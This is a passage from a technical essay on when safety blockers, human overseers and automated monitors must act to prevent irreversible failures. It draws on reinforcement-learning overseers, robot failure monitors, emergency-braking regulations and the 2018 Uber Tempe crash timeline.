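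The labels also train the network to treat some unsafe actions as safe. At frame 36, the overseer sends "up" as the safe action, although the agent loses the point whichever action it takes.

To label frame 10 correctly, the overseer would have to predict where the ball will arrive, know how fast the paddle moves, and work out that the agent has no time to spare. This is much of what a good player has to know. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says the scheme illustrates that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. Much of this advantage disappears at frame 10, because the overseer can recognise that staying still is fatal only by knowing that moving up would work now and that nothing would work later. In the case the 2017 paper describes, the overseer would have to see several times further ahead than in this example.

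Such judgements would also take more time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's total time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the average time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. This gives about 4.4 hours. The total was low partly because the beginner agent attempted the catastrophe so often. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. If the overseer also had to analyse the rally at every frame, t would rise as well, and a more complicated concept would probably require a larger N.

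In a short 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues estimate that constant human oversight of the whole Space Invaders training run would have taken 125 hours, compared with the 4 hours they spent on labelling. A human overseer would also have the same difficulty recognising the fatal action in time.

The fatal action is easier to find after the point is lost. In a video game, a program can return to each recorded frame and search for moves that would have saved the point. If the search is thorough, the overseer should have blocked at the last frame where the program finds such a move. Shperberg and colleagues suggest this backward search for accidents, but it requires a simulator or a good model of the environment, and a robot in a kitchen usually has neither.

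### What later methods do with the steps before a takeover

Robotics researchers face the same labelling problem when they train robots on human takeovers, in which a person watches the robot, takes the controls when something goes wrong, and later hands them back. Most of these methods are meant to improve the robot's own policy rather than train a blocker, but researchers still have to decide how to treat the steps before the takeover, which may include the mistake that caused it.

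People often step in well after that mistake. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They used a separately trained policy to estimate how promising each state and action was. The robot's actions looked about equally good whether or not the person took over at that step, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had declined.

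This was a small pilot study, and a stalled robot arm, unlike a fast car, can usually wait for help. But if people take over in response to a stretch of poor progress, the takeover label marks the end of that stretch. The Atari blocker would have particular trouble learning from such labels because it judged one frame and one action at a time.

#### Ignoring the earlier steps

One solution is to stop the robot from learning the actions that led to the takeover. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that trains a robot to imitate recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. The researchers found that their operator took about two seconds on average to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. Sirius therefore puts the 15 actions before each takeover in a separate class and gives them zero weight. When the researchers treated these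 actions like the robot's other actions, the trained policy performed worse in their simulated tasks. They used only one operator per task, and people's reaction times differ.

Zero weight keeps the robot from copying these actions but does not teach it that they were dangerous. The method in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) has a similar limit. It trains robots on whether whole episodes succeed or fail, but when a human intervenes, it credits the outcome only to the robot's actions after the intervention. Otherwise, a successful rescue would reinforce the mistakes that made it necessary.

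This risk is greater in Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, because it gives the robot a bonus for the human's corrective actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit some of that bonus to the earlier steps, which would teach the robot to get into trouble. The method prevents this by calculating the value of future states with a second value estimate that leaves the bonus out.

#### Sending a penalty backwards

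A penalty for the takeover, by contrast, should also discourage the earlier actions that led to it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study agents that receive −1 when a supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. They point out that an action may never trigger a stop itself and still lead to states from which a stop is unavoidable. Such states fit the definition of an irrecoverable state, with "intervention" in place of "catastrophe". An agent that minimises all its future stops has to avoid actions that lead to these states, and it can learn to do so without anyone relabelling the earlier mistake.

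However, the supervisor's timing does not improve, so catastrophes still happen while the agent learns if the supervisor stops it too late. The agent may also learn the wrong behavior from the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learns to stay away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task.

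#### Showing the human what comes next

A supervisor who can see the robot's likely path can intervene earlier, which improves the labels as they are collected. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use a driving simulator that shows where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its proposed action. The human takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.

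The method then assumes that the human's correction would also be right in the first L predicted states, and trains the agent to prefer it there. This extends the correction to the dangerous states the car would have reached, but leaves the steps before the takeover unchanged. If L is too small, the training data cover too few dangerous states, but if it is too large, the correction no longer suits the states it is applied to. In the driving simulator, four steps worked best.

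With real human supervisors, the trained agent succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the next-best method, and needed less human control during training. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried a similar preview on a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace. Compared with a standard method in which operators react to what the robot has already done, average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. The new method also changed how the robot learned from corrections, so earlier takeovers may account for only part of the gain. Robots trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, which is a more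 direct sign of the effect of earlier takeovers.

A preview helps only if it shows the catastrophe while the operator can still prevent it. A one-second preview is long enough for many errors by a slow car or a robot arm, but it would not warn an overseer about a Pong rally that is already going wrong hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

#### Moving the label earlier

In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) change the timing of the labels. They trained a monitor to detect mistakes by a two-armed sandwich-making robot, using the moments when an operator took over. They call the takeover a "lagging" indicator because the operator reacts some time after the action that caused the problem. Their labels therefore mark the failure as starting 1.5 seconds before the takeover. They exclude the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover from the monitor's failure training because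 it is unclear whether the robot was already failing then.

With these labels added to a set of hand-marked mistakes, the monitor flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%. The median warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover instead of 1.2, with the same rate of false alarms. Average precision, which measures how well the monitor separates failing frames from normal ones, rose from 0.38 to 0.82. But the test labels also came from takeovers, so Sa and colleagues caution that this score measures agreement with the operator rather than with an independent definition of failure. They also report that the monitor's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so it can warn before the operator acts and still be too late to prevent the mistake.

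A fixed shift corrects for a fairly constant delay, such as a person's reaction time, but the time between the fatal action and the takeover can vary much more. In the Pong example, moving the labels 15 frames earlier would make the blocker veto from frame 21, when the paddle would have time to move only 38 of the 60 pixels it needed. A shift of 26 frames would save the point. But if the ball were heading for a spot only 20 pixels away, the agent could safely wait until frame 30, and a blocker with the same shift would start interfering at frame 10.

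## Robots: finding the last moment at which stopping still works

Moving every label back by a fixed amount relies on a guess about when the mistake happened. If researchers can rerun the same episode, they can instead measure the deadline by intervening at different times and seeing which interventions work. In July 2026, two robotics groups published such measurements, for an arm that carries a loose object and for a simulated household robot. The failures are dropped objects and unfinished chores rather than injuries, so repeating them thousands of times is acceptable.

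### Replaying a run with the stop at different times

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray. Only friction holds the object in place, so it can slide off if the arm changes direction too quickly. Factories that move goods this way want fast deliveries, so the researchers ran the arm at its maximum joint speed. They counted a run as a failure if the object fell off while the arm was moving, and as a success if it stayed on the tray, even if it shifted.

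For the sled, simple arithmetic gives the last safe moment to brake. For the tray, the answer depends on friction, surface shape and material properties, which the researchers say nobody can identify reliably while the robot is working. They find the moment by experiment:

1. Run the movement until the object falls, and record the time as t_fail.
2. Replay the same movement, but trigger the emergency stop halfway between the start and t_fail.
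3. If the object stays on the tray, try a later stop. If it still falls, try an earlier one. Each new stop is at the midpoint of the range that remains.
4. Continue until a stop at one step saves the object and a stop at the next step does not.

The last step at which stopping still works is t_stop. A binary search finds it by halving the remaining range with every replay. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the object falls at step 64.

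| Replay | Emergency stop at step | What happens to the object | Possible values of t_stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Stays on | 32 to 63 |
| 2 | 48 | Falls | 32 to 47 |
| 3 | 40 | Stays on | 40 to 47 |
| 4 | 44 | Stays on | 44 to 47 |
| 5 | 46 | Falls | 44 or 45 |
| 6 | 45 | Falls | 44 |

Six replays are enough to find that t_stop is 44. The object remains on the tray for another 20 steps, but a blocker that triggers the emergency stop during that time is too late.

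The search assumes that if a stop works at one step, it also works at every earlier step. This holds for the sled but may not hold for the tray. An abrupt stop pushes the object towards the edge, so stopping at full speed might throw off an object that would stay on if the arm stopped slightly later, after slowing for a turn. The search would still end at a step where stopping works and stopping one step later fails, but stopping might work again after that.

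The result also applies only to the emergency stop. A gentler slowdown might save an object that an abrupt stop would throw off. Shangguan and colleagues describe everything after t_stop as past the "point of no return", but this is true only if the arm has no other way to save the object.

A computer can run all the replays in simulation, but on a physical robot someone has to put the object back and repeat the movement each time. Two physical replays are never exactly alike, so a stop close to the boundary may save the object once and fail the next time. Physical replays still let researchers see whether a stop works, which an annotator watching a video has to imagine.

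The group collected 5,775 simulated runs, 539 with boxes and 5,236 with various everyday objects. It also collected 254 physical runs with five types of box, two of which held goods that could shift inside.

### Training a monitor on the measured deadline

The researchers used these measurements to train a monitor that estimates the risk at each step. In a failed run, the training label rises along a smooth curve to 0.5 at t_stop and 1.0 at t_fail. The monitor raises an alarm when its estimate reaches 0.5.

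The values between the two measured times are interpolated, but they matter a great deal for training because the monitor learns from them what an approaching deadline looks like. When the researchers replaced the curve with a sudden jump, the share of correct alarms in simulation fell from 99.5% to 31.4%.

In the Pong example, the overseer permitted the fatal action because nothing looked wrong yet. These labels avoid that problem because they depend on whether a stop worked, so they can mark a step as too late even if the object still looks secure to a person.

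The monitor receives the latest five frames from two cameras, the arm's position and joint speeds, and its own recent risk estimates. It also tracks how far the object has moved and turned relative to the tray. Without this last measurement, it found 81.6% of failures in simulation instead of 99.5%.

Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if the run was going to fail and the alarm came before t_stop. They treat a late alarm as a false positive, even though the danger was real. Late alarms therefore lower the monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) but have little effect on its recall, because the researchers count a failure as missed only if the monitor never raises an alarm.

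Another score, the timeliness ratio, divides the time of a correct alarm by t_stop. A ratio of 0.5 means the alarm came halfway to the deadline, and 1.0 means it came at the last possible moment. The table gives the range of ratios for three sizes of the tray monitor's network and for ten variants of Fail-Detect, an existing method that checks for behaviour unlike that in successful runs.

| Monitor and setting | Precision | Accuracy | Recall | Timeliness ratio |
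|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray monitor, simulated | 0.967–0.995 | 0.986–0.997 | 0.995 | 0.923–0.964 |
| Tray monitor, physical | 0.900–0.944 | 0.933–0.963 | 0.978–0.985 | 0.910–0.932 |
| Fail-Detect, simulated | 0.369–0.389 | 0.369–0.389 | 1.000 | 0.082–0.267 |
| Fail-Detect, physical | 0.478–0.507 | 0.478–0.507 | 1.000 | 0.195–0.303 |

In the physical tests, 94.4% of the most precise version's alarms were correct. At most 5.6% came too late, since some of the incorrect alarms may have been ordinary false alarms. Each test set held only about 25 runs, although the researchers averaged the scores over ten splits of the data.

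Fail-Detect achieved perfect recall by raising an alarm in every run, usually within the first third of the time available. A blocker that stopped the arm at every such alarm would never be late, but it would also never let the arm finish a delivery. The comparison is not very demanding, because Fail-Detect was designed to work without examples of failure, while the tray monitor learned from thousands of labelled runs.

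The researchers treat a high timeliness ratio as good, since an early stop wastes the work the arm has already done. But a high ratio also leaves little room for error. If t_stop is 0.7 seconds into the run, an alarm at 93% of that time leaves about 0.05 seconds, or one to two camera frames. The researchers measured the deadline by triggering a real stop, so it already allows for the arm's braking, but any delay in processing the images has to fit into those 0.05 seconds.

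Shangguan and colleagues used the monitor to slow the arm down as the risk rose, instead of waiting to stop it. The arm moved at full speed when the risk was 0 and at its minimum speed when the risk reached 0.5. In one example, the arm dropped its object about 0.86 seconds into a movement that should have taken 1.2 seconds. With the speed control, it completed the movement in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the beginning would have taken at least 1.8. This is a single example, but it illustrates how slowing gradually makes the timing of one alarm less important, because the arm has already slowed considerably by the time the risk approaches 0.5.

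### Actions the robot can no longer take back

Some robots keep moving for a while after an alarm because they have to compute what to do next. This is a particular problem for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are slow to run, so many of them produce a block of actions at once.

In *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the robot carries out actions in blocks of 50 at ten per second, so it can act for five seconds before the model processes a new image. If an object slips out of the gripper early in a block, the arm may keep moving for several seconds without it.

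The researchers added a monitor that checks the camera images during the block. A separate model predicts what the cameras should show if the planned actions are having their expected effect. The monitor compares these predictions with the real images and combines the differences over several steps into a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, an alarm vetoes the remaining actions in the block, and the robot's main model generates a substitute for them.

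Computing the replacement takes a median of 286 milliseconds, so the system allows three steps for it, during which the robot keeps carrying out the old actions. In the paper's illustration, an object slips at step 15 and the monitor raises an alarm at step 20. The robot still carries out the old actions at steps 20, 21 and 22, and starts the replacement at step 23. If the computation takes longer than planned, the robot carries out more of the old block and discards the part of the replacement that is already out of date.

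An alarm must therefore come at least three steps before the last moment when a replacement could work. The monitor adds little delay, since 95% of its checks take at most 16.4 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues also tried rerunning the main model after every image and using its uncertainty as the warning. This required about 382 extra evaluations per run, and the slower ones took more than 330 milliseconds, over three times as long as the step they were checking.

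### What counts as a timely alarm

To test the monitor, the researchers disturbed a simulated robot as it worked through 12 kitchen tasks. They knocked the robot or an object, briefly shifted its joints, or moved an object it needed. For each disturbed run that would fail without help, they recorded two times:

- The **onset** is when the deviation first becomes observable, according to an annotator.
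- The **irreversibility time** is the earliest time after which none of the replacements they tested can restore the task to success.

An alarm is timely if

onset ≤ alarm time and alarm time + computation delay < irreversibility time

An alarm before the onset does not count, because it cannot be a response to the disturbance. Timely recall is the share of these failing runs in which the first alarm meets both conditions.

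The researchers compared their monitor with two controls. One predicts the next images without knowing the robot's actions, so it cannot easily tell a slipping object from one the robot is moving on purpose. They trained the other on data with shuffled actions, so the actions no longer matched their consequences. They set all three to raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal runs.

| Monitor | Timely recall | Steps to spare in timely cases | Disturbed tasks completed |
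|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 77.9% | 13.2 | 47.6% |
| Images only | 48.6% | 6.1 | 35.2% |
| Shuffled actions | 37.9% | 4.2 | 31.0% |

Using the planned actions gave the robot more timely alarms and about twice as much time to spare, without more false alarms. Combining evidence over several steps also helped; a version that judged each difference separately reached a timely recall of only 66.1%. Single differences are noisy, so a monitor that relies on them probably needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which may offset any time saved by not waiting for more evidence.

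The full monitor raised an alarm at some point in all 1,080 disturbed runs. In the 22.1% of failures without a timely alarm, the first alarm came either before the disturbance was observable or too late for a replacement to help.

The robot's confidence predicted these failures poorly. In a separate set of undisturbed runs, 48.4% of failures were cases where the main model showed little uncertainty when it committed to a block, but the monitor then found a high risk. The model's confidence in its plan cannot account for an object slipping two seconds later.

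An alarm raised before the irreversibility time can still come too late, because that time marks when the last of several tested replacements stops working, and the one the robot uses may fail sooner. When Liu and colleagues allowed only one intervention per run, their best method rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, but caused failures in 2.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. The 47.6% in the table is higher because it includes tasks that survived the disturbance anyway, and because the robot could intervene more than once.

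The deadline also depends on which replacements the researchers tried. A robot with better recovery skills might save some of the runs they classified as lost, since they say "irreversibility" here does not mean physical impossibility. For 186 natural failures, in which nobody had disturbed the robot, two annotators marked the last recoverable time without seeing the monitor's output. Timely recall on these failures was 70.4%, but this figure depends on human judgement rather than tests of actual repairs.

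Liu and colleagues also varied the computation delay while keeping the alarms the same. The table shows how often the robot completed a disturbed task when it replaced the rest of the block and when it ignored the alarm until the next block.

| Delay | Replace the rest of the block | Wait for the next block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 53.2% | 34.0% |
| 0.3 seconds | 47.6% | 34.0% |
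| 0.5 seconds | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| 1 second | 31.4% | 34.0% |

With a delay of one second, responding to the alarm was slightly worse than ignoring it. The same was true of every other replacement method tested. By the time the new actions arrive, fewer of the old ones are left to replace, and the new ones are based on an image that is a second old. A faster computer could therefore make the intervention useful without any change to the monitor.

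Stronger disturbances were easier to detect in time but harder to recover from. Timely recall rose from 71.2% for light disturbances to 82.0% for heavy ones, while the share of recoverable cases fell from 90.4% to 42.1%. All these results come from simulated kitchens, where failure means the robot does not finish a chore. Liu and colleagues say they still need to test the system on real hardware.

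### The onset of failure is a different moment

Finding the last safe moment takes many replays, but researchers often have only a recording. In that case, they can compare the time of an alarm with the onset of failure, when something first visibly goes wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* for a monitor that learns only from whether each run succeeded or failed.

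The training method gives each step a failure score and applies two rules. The highest score in a failed run should be higher than the highest score in a successful one. Within a failed run, scores should average higher after their sharpest rise than before it. This lets the monitor learn roughly where a failure begins without anyone marking that moment in the training data.

The researchers checked the timing of their monitor's alarms by having GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, mark when failure began in videos of simulated runs. They also compared GPT-5.2's annotations with human ones. The monitor raised its alarms near the marked times, and across a range of thresholds it balanced speed and accuracy better than the other methods they tested.

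One of those methods, SAFE-MLP, treats every step of a failed run as a failure during training but gives later steps more weight. The weight rises at a fixed rate regardless of when the robot makes its mistake. A detector trained this way can be accurate but raise its alarms late. Park and colleagues measured both accuracy and timing on a physical arm handling cubes. "Balanced accuracy" gives equal weight to successful and failed runs, and "time-weighted accuracy" also penalizes late alarms.

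| Cube tasks | Detector | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | SAFE-MLP | 99.2% | 84.7% |
| Seen in training | Hide-and-Seek | 96.6% | 85.2% |
| New | SAFE-MLP | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| New | Hide-and-Seek | 91.4% | 80.0% |

On familiar tasks, SAFE-MLP classified more runs correctly than Park and colleagues' monitor but had a slightly lower time-weighted score, so it must have lost more credit for late alarms. The difference is small, and the reverse was true in simulated tests with a different robot policy, where SAFE-MLP lost slightly less credit for lateness.

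Even an alarm raised exactly at the onset may come too late, because the robot may already have passed the point of no return. Either event can come first, since the onset depends on what an observer can see and the point of no return depends on what the robot can still do.

| Situation | Onset of failure | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| An arm fails to grasp a can and stops | The failed grasp | Much later, if the arm still has time to try again |
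| A book begins to slip from a gripper | The first visible slip | Soon afterwards, when tightening the grip no longer helps |
| The sled coasts towards the cliff | When it looks too close to the edge | Possibly earlier, when braking can no longer stop it |

An alarm at the onset is early enough to help with the can and may be early enough for the book if the gripper reacts quickly, but it can be useless for the sled. Many of the failures that Park and colleagues show are like the can or the book, with robots that miss an object, drop it or get stuck. Good timing relative to the onset in these tasks is little evidence that an alarm would come early enough to stop a fast vehicle.

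For their measure, Liu and colleagues needed the onset to exclude alarms unrelated to the disturbance and the irreversibility time to exclude alarms that came too late. The tray experiment measures only the deadline, so an alarm long before the object begins to slide still counts as correct if the object later falls.

Detection speed also limits which failures a monitor can prevent. Park and colleagues' monitor takes about one millisecond per step. A general vision-language model they tested for comparison, which judged the robot's progress from the images, took 2.343 seconds per step and was less accurate. The arm in Shangguan and colleagues' example dropped its object after 0.86 seconds, before a monitor that slow could have produced its first result.

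### When the alarm has to wait for evidence

Some monitors check whether a mathematical guarantee of safety still fits what the robot is doing. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, developed such a method. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state x and meets three conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
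- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

If these conditions hold, the probability that a run starting at x₀ ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀). If B(x₀) is 0.02, for example, the run has at least a 98% chance of staying safe. But if a program learned the certificate from data, the third condition may fail when the real robot behaves differently from that data.

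The monitor looks for evidence of this by watching whether B rises more than it should. It keeps a score M, which starts at 1 and changes at each step:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ × (B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)))

The number λₜ controls how strongly the score M reacts to a change in B. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. If the certificate is valid, the probability that M ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5%.

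A score that has to rise this far can produce late alarms. In the simplest version of the monitor, λₜ is 1/B(xₜ), so M equals B(xₜ)/B(x₀). If B starts at 0.02, the alarm comes when B reaches 0.4, which can happen while the robot is still safe. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm comes only when B reaches 2, so if B stays below 1 throughout the safe region, the monitor cannot raise an alarm until the robot is already unsafe.

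Cao and colleagues' own version adjusts λₜ to recent changes, reacting more strongly if B has been rising steadily. It can detect a bad certificate earlier from some starting states, but they do not claim that it always does. They stress that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict danger. A robot can move towards an unsafe state without triggering an alarm if its movement is consistent with the certificate's probabilities.

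The designer can make the monitor raise alarms sooner by lowering the alarm threshold at the start of a run, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. In one setting the researchers tested, over 400 steps, the threshold begins at about 37% of its final value. With α at 5%, the score must reach about 7.4 at the start instead of 20, and the guaranteed upper limit on false alarms rises to about 13.6%. The researchers prove that no threshold schedule fixed in advance can go below 1/α at any step and still guarantee the original limit in every case.

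Their default setting makes the monitor slower to intervene. The threshold starts at about 55 times its final value so that the monitor does not react to brief disturbances, such as a drone's wobble after takeoff. This reduces unnecessary interventions, but the researchers acknowledge that it also makes the monitor less sensitive to dangers that develop quickly.

Cao and colleagues also connected the monitor to a predefined intervention for a vision-language-action robot policy. This reduced the number of unsafe runs, so at least some alarms came early enough for the intervention to work. To find out whether the remaining unsafe runs were late vetoes, researchers would have to replay them with the same intervention at earlier steps, as Shangguan and colleagues did with the tray. The monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds of computation per step, which does not include the work lost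 when an intervention interrupts a task.

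## Driving: emergency braking and human safety drivers

The robotics researchers found the last safe moment by replaying a failure with the stop at different times. Nobody can replay a fatal crash on a public road, but a car braking in a straight line is predictable enough that the last safe moment to brake can be calculated.

The safety driver in a self-driving test car and automatic emergency braking (AEB) are both blockers that have to act before a crash becomes unavoidable. AEB applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted.

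### The last moment to brake

A car's stopping distance is given by the same formula as the robot's in Fraichard's example, v²/2a. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of a = 8 m/s² on a dry road, this is 25 metres. The car covers that distance in 1.25 seconds at its original speed, so the brakes must take hold at least 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise reach a stationary obstacle. In general, this minimum time is v/2a.

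Suppose a blocker acts 0.5 seconds before contact instead. The car has 10 metres left, and hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 8 × 10) = √240 ≈ 15.5 m/s

The blocker was right about the danger and the brakes worked perfectly, but the car still crashes at 56 km/h.

If braking is delayed, the blocker has to detect the danger earlier. When the brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after detection, the car travels another 6 metres before it starts to slow. This raises the total stopping distance to 31 metres, so the blocker has to detect the danger 1.55 seconds before contact.

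An engineer who tested only at 20 m/s on dry roads might set the threshold at 1.25 seconds. The table shows what happens in other conditions, assuming no delays and a maximum braking of 1 m/s² on ice.

| Speed and surface | Distance needed to stop | Latest braking before contact | Result of braking at 1.25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry | 6.25 m | 0.63 s | Stops with room to spare |
| 20 m/s, dry | 25 m | 1.25 s | Just stops |
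| 40 m/s, dry | 100 m | 2.5 s | Hits at 28.3 m/s |
| 20 m/s, ice | 200 m | 10 s | Hits at 18.7 m/s |

The same threshold triggers braking too late at motorway speed and is nearly useless on ice, but at 10 m/s it makes the car brake twice as early as necessary.

### Why emergency braking waits

A driver can often steer around an obstacle after it is too late to brake. A car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2/5) ≈ 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, whatever its forward speed. This ignores the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten out again, but it shows why steering becomes the better option as speed rises.

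With these figures, a system that brakes only when no evasive manoeuvre remains would prevent the crash at 10 m/s, because the car can stop if it brakes 0.9 seconds before contact. At 20 m/s it would hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s, and at 40 m/s it would hit at 32 m/s. Above about 50 km/h, a system that never interrupts a driver who could still swerve will allow some crashes that earlier braking would have prevented.

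Designers accept this partly because a driver who intends to swerve or overtake looks much like one who has not noticed the car ahead. False braking is also dangerous, since the vehicle behind may not stop in time. In Land Line's *NHTSA* (2026), an article for truck drivers, truckers describe false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a bend. US regulators have been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them.

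Late braking can still reduce harm. The car that slows from 20 to 10.6 m/s hits with 28% of its original kinetic energy. If the obstacle is a person crossing the road, slowing may also give them time to get out of the way.

Crash records suggest that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many collisions. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. She found no such benefit on unlit roads at night or where the speed limit was 50 mph or higher.

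### What regulators require

UN Regulation No. 152, the 2020 rule on automatic emergency braking in cars, allows late braking. An unloaded car approaching a stationary one at up to 40 km/h must avoid hitting it. From 50 km/h, the car may still hit at up to 25 km/h, and from 60 km/h, at up to 35 km/h. A car could meet all three limits by braking at 8 m/s² only once it was 0.7 seconds from contact at its initial speed.

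UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that steer and brake on their own within a lane, and its deadline changes with speed. If another car cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to contact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. There are further conditions, including how long the other car's sideways movement has been visible. The formula is the v/2a deadline with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a difference of 20 m/s, it gives about 2 seconds.

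The United States has adopted a more demanding standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), but manufacturers do not have to meet it yet. This rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, covers new cars and light trucks, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a vehicle must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

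At 62 mph (27.7 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so it must start braking 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. A driver could wait roughly another 0.8 seconds and still avoid the collision by swerving. A system that meets the requirement therefore has to brake in some situations that an alert driver would have resolved by steering.

Manufacturers object that the technology is not ready and that the system would intervene too often. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and predicts erratic driving that will confuse motorists, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026). NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests for changes in November 2024. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court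 paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the standard.

Large manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The change is still a proposal with a 60-day comment period, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reads like a final decision. The agency reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

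Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

Under a separate US proposal for cars with no brake pedal, NHTSA would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits the braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The measurement would include any delay in the brakes but not the time the system takes to notice the danger and decide to brake, so a car could pass the test and still send the command too late.

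### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own automated driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, while an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a detailed timeline.

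| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, which it soon predicts will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
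| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman. The car was travelling at 39 mph on impact, having slowed from about 44 mph for a planned turn.

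#### Why the system recognised the emergency so late

The system detected the woman early but missed the danger for the next 4.4 seconds because it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross its path. Each time her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then assumed that she was stationary or would travel along the lane she was in. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

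Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. After the system recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for another second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms, but the car did not tell the operator when the delay began.

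When the one-second period ended, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so responding too late to prevent a collision also meant braking less.

#### When braking could still have prevented the impact

Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. From 44 mph it needed about 21 metres to stop, so the last safe intervention time for full braking was about 1.1 seconds before impact.

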